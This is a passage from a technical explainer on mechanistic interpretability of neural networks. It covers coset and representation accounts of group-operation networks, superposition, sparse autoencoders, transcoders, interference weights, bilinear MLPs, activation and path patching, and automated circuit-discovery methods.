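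Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign. They argued that the patterns Chughtai and colleagues had seen were a by-product of cosets. A network that counts the cosets shared by $c$ and the right answer produces logits that correlate with the trace. Much of the evidence therefore fits both accounts.

### What the unified account settled

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both papers had missed. The standard representation contains five vectors, one for each place, and the permutations only rearrange these vectors among themselves. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and so to a starting place $i$ and a final place $j$. All 25 neurons use the same list of five numbers, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

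Let $s_k$ be the number for place $k$. If the first permutation moves $i$ to $k$ and the second moves $l$ to $j$, the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_l - s_k)$, and its output lowers the logit of every permutation that moves $i$ to $j$. This never lowers the logit of the right answer, because $l$ and $k$ are then the same place. For a wrong answer, the five differences $s_l - s_k$ add up to zero, but they can't all be zero if the five numbers are different. At least one is therefore positive, so the wrong answer ends up with a lower logit than the right one.

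Both earlier papers were therefore right about individual neurons, whose weights are combinations of the entries of a representation's matrices and are also constant on cosets. Neither had explained how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with the same number of dimensions. The other representation needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

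To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The program based on their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. The one based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them, though Wu and colleagues concede that a less pessimistic calculation might have done better. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct. The results went in the same direction as before, so those interventions were weak evidence for the coset account.

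For about half of the networks, Wu and colleagues' account gave no useful guarantee either. In many of these, the neurons did not share one list of numbers, or some of the 25 pairs were missing. So even with the task and architecture fixed, the complete algorithm is known for only about half of the networks.

### Approximate cosets

Cosets don't immediately help with addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime and the group has no useful subgroups. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a looser version of the coset idea. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number to a coset, and only one number is in both cosets.

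Waves can narrow the answer down in a similar way. In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequency 1 gave positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6. Only the right answer, 2, is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out this "approximate Chinese remainder theorem".

They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The input to almost every first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ at the same frequency. They could replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy across a wide range of training settings. With modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks were more likely to learn frequencies that produce them.

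McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula gives six random frequencies for a 90 per cent chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least a tenth of its own value. For modulus 1,130, it gives eight. This explains why a network can work with as few as five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues found, but not why training selects so few. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use nearly all the available frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

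Almost any network that adds using several waves would fit the template. Its more specific predictions, about the number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets, are better evidence that it describes something real. The authors conjecture that it extends to all groups, but they tested only modular addition and relied on work by Stander and colleagues for permutations.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur in practice. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined their inputs. These inputs occupy four dimensions if each neuron's two waves have independent phases, but only two if the phases are the same, because the inputs then depend only on the sum of the embeddings, as in the Pizza. Two dimensions explained over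 99 per cent of the variance in the inputs with both fixed and ordinary attention, even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side needed four dimensions.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer begin the calculation in much the same way. It doesn't explain the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 in distance irrelevance, which is computed from the logits. Nanda and colleagues also found two heads that do multiply. The Clock and the Pizza may be better understood as the ends of a range, and Zhong and colleagues suggested that hybrids exist.

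### Weights, features and steps

Two networks with different random starting weights will not end up with the same weights, even if they learn the same algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that sufficiently wide ReLU networks can add correctly with weights that follow either cosine waves or square waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that networks can also add correctly if each neuron has one frequency and independent random phases for the two inputs, and its output phase is the sum of those two phases. Comparing networks weight by weight would treat all of these as different.

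Networks trained on the same task learn features (frequencies or representations) from the same set, but which ones they learn varies. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same architecture on permutations of five objects, and the networks differed in both how many representations they learned and which ones. They call this weak universality. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend their earlier analysis of modular addition to explain why the networks' features come from the same set. They prove that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The proof assumes two-layer networks that square their inputs and train on every pair. It also shows that each neuron uses the representation's matrices in a simple,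 rank-one form. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes this result as essentially equivalent to the main claim of Wu and colleagues.

Whether features match can also depend on how a researcher looks for them. Furuta and colleagues reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looks for waves over exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, their product is $3^6$, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, so a Clock can do it. But its waves look disordered when the numbers are in their usual order.

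The Clock and the Pizza differ in the sequence of steps from input to output, and this difference has practical consequences. With only one circle left in its embeddings, the Pizza network failed at particular values of $a-b$, whereas the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem covers both networks but doesn't predict which will fail on a given input pair.

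## Why MLP neurons are hard to read, and ways of reading them

Researchers could explain many MLP neurons in the networks that add numbers or combine permutations, because those tasks have few inputs and known answers. Language modeling has neither, and the matrix products that show what attention heads do don't work for a language model's MLP layers.

A head's OV matrix is the same for every input, whereas the matrix that describes an MLP layer depends on which neurons ReLU sets to zero. For a given input, the layer multiplies the residual stream by $W_{out} D W_{in}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron the input activates and a 0 for each of the others. A layer with 512 neurons has up to $2^{512}$ versions of $D$, or about $10^{154}$.

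A researcher could instead read the neurons one at a time. A neuron's row in $W_{in}$ shows what activates it, and its column in $W_{out}$ shows what it adds to the residual stream. This works well if each neuron has one meaning, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron with several meanings polysemantic.

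The usual explanation is superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for language. For example, very few tokens relate to Martin Luther King.

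### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to understand fully. Each network receives a list $x$ of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list $Wx$, and tries to recover the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. The entry of $W^{\top}W$ for two features is the dot product of their directions, which measures how much they overlap. Perfect recovery would require $W^{\top}W$ to be the identity matrix, with no overlap between features, and that takes as many dimensions as there are features.

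The training data were artificial, so Elhage and colleagues could control how rare the features were. Each feature was absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They gave one network five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

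Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring corners are 144 degrees apart. If the columns have length 1, the overlaps are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. The table shows what this network computes, without the bias, when each feature present has a strength of 1.

| Features present | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
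| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

With only feature 1 present, ReLU removes both errors of −0.81 but leaves the two of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those too. If $b$ is −0.45 and every column is 20 per cent longer, the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. But the bias also weakens faint signals, so feature 1 at half strength comes out as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks ended up with a slight negative bias and slightly longer columns to compensate.

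When features 1 and 3 are both present, the error is much worse, because the largest output is for feature 2, which is absent. Such collisions are uncommon if features are rare. Two or more features occur together in 8 per cent of inputs when each is present 10 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent when each is present half the time.

Elhage and colleagues explain the choice of arrangement as a trade-off. Take the five inputs in which a single feature is present at full strength, and suppose that all the features matter equally and there is no bias. The total squared error is then

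$$\sum_i \left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 ,$$

where $W_i$ is the column for feature $i$. The first sum is the cost of ignoring features and the second is the cost of overlap. Representing two features and ignoring three costs 3. Two opposite pairs, with one feature ignored, cost 1, and the pentagon costs 0.95. Without ReLU, the negative overlaps count as well and the pentagon costs 7.5, so a purely linear network does better to ignore three features.

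With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the networks arranged features in pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model. They also found that superposition made the networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause errors. Slight changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large change in one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) later used the same toy model to test its method for splitting weights into components.

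### Computing with overlapping features

An MLP layer has to compute with features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition allows both by training networks with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features if the features don't share neurons.

When features were common, each neuron responded to only one. As features became rarer, more neurons responded to several, and when each feature was present one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to have a single meaning if a researcher looks only at the inputs that activate it most.

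Neurons can become polysemantic with or without superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that superposition helps a network emulate circuits, and work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparsity.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. To prevent superposition, Bricken and colleagues went as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 = 0.82$.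 If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave up on changing the model and looked for features in the activations of an ordinary one. They chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they called the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand".

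Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the neuron values as a combination of a few features. From the list of neuron values $x$ it computes feature activations $f$, and from these it rebuilds an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and the set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so a few features out of thousands have to reconstruct $x$ for each token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of neuron values, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

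One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so searching the neurons would have missed the feature. Other features respond to DNA sequences, to Hebrew, and to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

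The team picked these examples by hand. For a broader comparison, one author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote explanations of features and neurons, then used them to judge which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance is 50 per cent.

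The dictionary loses some information. Replacing the neuron values with the autoencoder's approximation removed 21 per cent of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides. With the largest dictionary, this fell to 5.5 per cent.

### Transcoders

In a one-layer model, multiplying a feature's direction by $W_{out}$ and then $W_U$ gives the approximate effect of the active feature on every logit. How the MLP layer computes the feature is harder to read from the weights, because the computation typically involves very many neurons, each with its own ReLU.

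Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why this is a problem in deeper models. An experiment on one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates another feature after the MLP layer, but it can't show whether Polish surnames always activate that later feature or whether English surnames would too.

A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP layer instead of its activations. It takes the layer's input $x$ and learns to predict the layer's output, using a much wider set of features and a similar sparsity penalty:

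$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}.$$

Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the input. The dot product $d_i\cdot e_j$ is a fixed weight between two features, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. Similarly, $W_E^{\top}e_j$ gives the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on feature $j$. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

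Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to identify features without seeing any text that activated them. They could use the weights between features and the activations on passages they couldn't read. They traced one feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then checked the text and found that the guess was correct.

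They also revisited how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on this task, and matching that took many more neurons. But even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer, and one feature that raised all years about equally made the results worse.

Transcoders seem to preserve a model's predictions as well as sparse autoencoders do. In GPT-2 Small and in Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, they did at least as well for a given number of active features. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The transcoder method treats attention patterns as fixed,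 so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

### Interference weights

Even with the right features, the weights between them can be misleading. The pentagon network's task is only to copy five features, which are unrelated in the data. Yet $W^{\top}W$ has entries of 0.31 between neighbouring features and −0.81 between the others, because five directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Someone reading this matrix as a circuit would wrongly conclude that feature 1 activates feature 2 and suppresses feature 3.

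Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such entries interference weights. They consider two main definitions. The first compares the observed weights with those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it wouldn't increase the loss. When they trained two toy networks from different random starts, the useful weights were large and positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't separate them.

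*Towards Monosemanticity* found matching Arabic features in two separately trained models. The features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23. The effects on Arabic tokens agreed, and most of the disagreement came from the many other tokens, where the effects looked like noise.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified individual interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. On the direct path from the token "IN", the largest weight goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is in the table $W_U W_E$, which doesn't involve a dictionary, so a faulty dictionary can't have caused it.

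To find the most important weights, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's output probabilities on real text. Ranked this way, "utions" falls far down the list for "IN", and the top entries are plausible upper-case continuations such as "T" and "E". Nearly all of the most influential weights were helpful, but further down the list, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

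The size of a weight was a good guide to its importance for only some features. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text go to tokens that begin Chinese characters, as expected. But the largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks come from positions in the text, and these weights matter little. A second path through the attention heads contributes nearly the opposite amount, so the two add up to a roughly constant value.

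### Removing the non-linearity

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, changed the MLP layer to make it easier to read. Many current language models use gated layers, which multiply two sets of values together after passing one of them through a non-linear function. A bilinear layer leaves out that function:

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

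where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs. For any output direction, such as the logit for one answer, a single symmetric matrix $Q$ contains all the weights involved, and its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give

$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

This is exactly what the layer computes for every input. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is large only when both inputs are large. It equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. If only one input is nonzero, the two terms cancel.

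Pearce and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One feature activates on words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It needs both a negation and a feature that predicts negative words, so after "not", the model switches from predicting "bad" to predicting "good". The feature has two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone reproduce its activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but in a broader check on three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

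The results are clearest for image classifiers. In models trained to recognise handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and the top eigenvectors for the digit 5 picked out its horizontal top stroke. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design image masks that made a model misread digits. They did this without running the model or training anything.

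They then took on a public challenge to work out a classifier's secret rule. The classifier answered "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear version of the classifier, a single eigenvector contained the rule. The image's dot product with that eigenvector is squared, so the picture and its negative produce the same response. The method doesn't work on the original classifier, which isn't bilinear.

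Bilinear layers give up little accuracy, reaching the same loss for the same training time and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), reported that further training can convert an existing language model to bilinear layers. Depth is a bigger obstacle, because the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. For deep models, including language models, Pearce and colleagues still relied on sparse autoencoders to supply meaningful output directions.

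### Objections to learned dictionaries, and where the methods stand

A dictionary might describe the text more than the model. Arabic script is a distinct category in the training data, and an autoencoder could pick it up from activations even if the model made no use of it. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the model's weights and training a new dictionary. Many of the new features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also point out that the autoencoder isn't trained on what the model does with a feature, so when a feature's effect on the output matches what activates it, the match must come from the model. This answers the concern well for the features they tested, but it doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will remain accurate on text unlike its training data, a concern Pearce and colleagues raise.

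A replacement can also give the right outputs by the wrong steps. For example, suppose a layer computes $|x|$ by adding the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If 3 were the only positive value in the data, a transcoder could use $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ in place of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. It would match the layer on all the data, but for $x = 10$ it would give 24 instead of 10. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how transcoders can go wrong. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions.

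There is also no obviously correct dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64. With 4,096 features they found three: one responds mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. They suggest that small dictionaries summarise a finer set of true features, in which case the exact size matters less. In support of this, features from two separately trained models matched fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But a survey of the field by Barez and colleagues lists duplicated features, features that never activate, and features that change with the random seed among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

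Dictionaries have made individual features much easier to interpret, but they haven't yet made the weights of even a tiny language model readable as a whole. Turner and colleagues studied a model with 2.9 million parameters, which become 331 million when written out as separate weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. Removing the 70 per cent with the least influence increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.07 nats, but still left about 50 million weights to interpret. Cutting the number to about 2.9 million, the size of the original model, badly damaged the model's predictions.

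A better way to choose which weights to remove probably wouldn't help much, since nearly half of the sampled weights improved the predictions at least slightly. Turner and colleagues think the larger problem is the choice of units. The same model might need far fewer weights if its tokens were first sorted into groups such as languages or parts of speech. Olah and colleagues say Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace the model's computation on one prompt at a time, were designed largely to avoid interference weights.

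## Finding and testing a circuit by intervening on the network

Weights show which connections a network could use, but some large weights hardly matter on real inputs, such as the one from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' model. To find out which connections do matter, researchers change an activation while the network runs and measure how the output changes, though the result applies only to the inputs they test.

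### What to put in place of an activation

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activation. For example, a head might write either 9 or 11 along some direction, depending on the prompt, while later layers are tuned to a value of about 10.

- Zero ablation writes 0. This removes the information, but it may also break the later layers, which have never received a value so far from 10.
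- Mean ablation writes the average over a set of prompts, here 10. This is much gentler, although no actual prompt produces a 10.
- Resampling ablation writes the head's output on another prompt, so 9 or 11. The value is always realistic, but it may be the wrong one, and then it misleads the later layers instead of leaving them uninformed.

Mean and resampling ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If the next word is a name in all of them, a head that signals "a name comes next" still does so after the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include that signal in the circuit, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model chooses between names.

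### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching is resampling ablation with a carefully matched pair of prompts. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In the corrupted version, "Sally" replaces the second "John", so that Mary and John become about equally likely. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To test one attention head, a researcher would:

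1. run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output,
2. run the model on the original prompt, overwriting the head's output with the saved one, and
3. let the later layers finish and measure the logit difference again.

If the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the head's information about the second name was worth 1.0.

A researcher can also do the reverse, running the corrupted prompt and restoring one activation from the original. The two experiments can give different results. If two heads both supply the name and either is enough, overwriting one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one brings the correct answer back.

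Patching a head changes the input to every later component, so the result doesn't show which components use the head's output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to separate these effects. They changed what one head sends to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head, and kept the other heads from passing the change on. The layers after the receiver then ran as usual. If the receiver is the logits, the experiment measures the head's direct effect on the answer. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to any number of paths.

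### How GPT-2 Small chooses between two names

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. They generated sentences from 15 templates and took the replacement activations from the same templates filled with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

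Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 with a large positive direct effect. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it. When they multiplied the representations of names by each head's OV matrix and the unembedding, the right name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads had a large negative effect. One of them, head 7 in layer 10, is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later studied.

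Path patching into the name movers' queries then identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first one. The values of these four heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition. Some of those attend from the second "John" to the first, and others are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". Here the induction heads mainly supply the position of the repeated name rather than predict the next token. In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and copies the remaining one.

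The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it except the MLP layers, the logit difference was 87 per cent of the full model's. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads.

A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's answers and still miss parts that the model would use. To check, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results were similar when they chose the heads at random. When they searched for the heads whose removal made the results differ most, the gap reached up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model's logit difference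 than the 26-head circuit, but matched the model less closely when they removed random sets of heads.

The explanation did make a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for an extra sentence about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

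### Docstrings, trees and multiplication

Researchers can explain a model's behavior more completely when the model has fewer parts. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023), Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a small language model documents a Python function. The function's definition lists its arguments, for example "state, size, shape", and the docstring describes them in the same order. After the entries for "state" and "size", the next should be for "shape".

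They ran the model on corrupted prompts and replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from the original prompts. The circuit they found works like a longer version of induction. One head finds "size", the last argument described in the docstring. Heads in the final layer use this to find the argument that follows "size" in the definition, and copy it. This takes three levels of composition. One head does different jobs in different parts of the prompt, so a single label for it would be misleading.

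In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's connections in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the output is the path from root to goal. The network solved 99.7 per cent of unseen cases.

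The network works backwards from the goal. For each connection, the first layer stores the parent node at the child node's position. Each later layer can then look up one more parent, climbing from the goal towards the root. Six layers allow only a few such steps, so the network also builds pieces of the path at other token positions in parallel and joins them later. Brinkmann and colleagues supported this account with interventions and with linear classifiers trained on the activations. The limit on the number of steps follows from the mechanism and would be hard to infer from the network's high accuracy.

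*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to explain why a small transformer reached less than 1 per cent accuracy after ordinary training on four-digit multiplication. A two-layer transformer with four heads per layer learned the task perfectly when the training data included the intermediate steps at first and then gradually left them out.

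The middle digits of a product are the hardest, because they depend on many pairs of input digits. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the successful network, the middle digits responded to every input digit they should depend on, but in the other network some of these effects were missing. The successful network's first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier token positions, and its second layer retrieves those used for each output digit. When an otherwise ordinary network was also trained to predict the running sum, its accuracy rose to 99 per cent, so the architecture was capable of multiplication even though ordinary training did not find the solution.

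### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding these circuits by hand took many patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this step. It treats each head and MLP layer as a node. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and each term in that sum is an edge. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately.

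1. Start at the output with every edge in place.
2. For each edge into the current node, replace what it carries with the activation from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using a quantity called KL divergence. If the replacement increases it by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the earlier nodes.

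ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge tested. When the task was to complete a war's dates with a later year, it kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges of hand-found circuits from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 for docstrings, 0.87 for indirect objects and 0.85 for years, but with zero ablation the scores fell to 0.91, 0.54 and 0.70. ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, and the hand-found circuits are themselves an unreliable standard for judging it.

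Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of each replacement from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If an edge carries $z$ on the original prompt and $z'$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the measure $L$ is

$$(z'-z)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. However, its individual estimates were poor, explaining only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects in the docstring model. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept worked better than attribution patching alone.

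A gradient describes only small changes, so the estimate can be wrong when the replacement is large. Suppose that $L = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, with $z = -1$ on the original prompt and $z' = 2$ on the corrupted one. The true change in $L$ is 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five evenly spaced points (1.4, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −1), the average gradient is 0.6. Multiplying it by the change in $z$, which is 3, gives an estimate of 1.8.

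This version, called EAP-IG, made a large difference on some tasks. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits from plain attribution patching did not work at all until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because the method scored the essential edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer too low. But on the indirect-object task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits based on true patching effects quickly passed 80 per cent.

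All these methods start again for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single network, the policy, to prune circuits in GPT-2 Small for many behaviours. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 edges. At each step, the policy removes up to 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one node, or stops. Its reward is the change in

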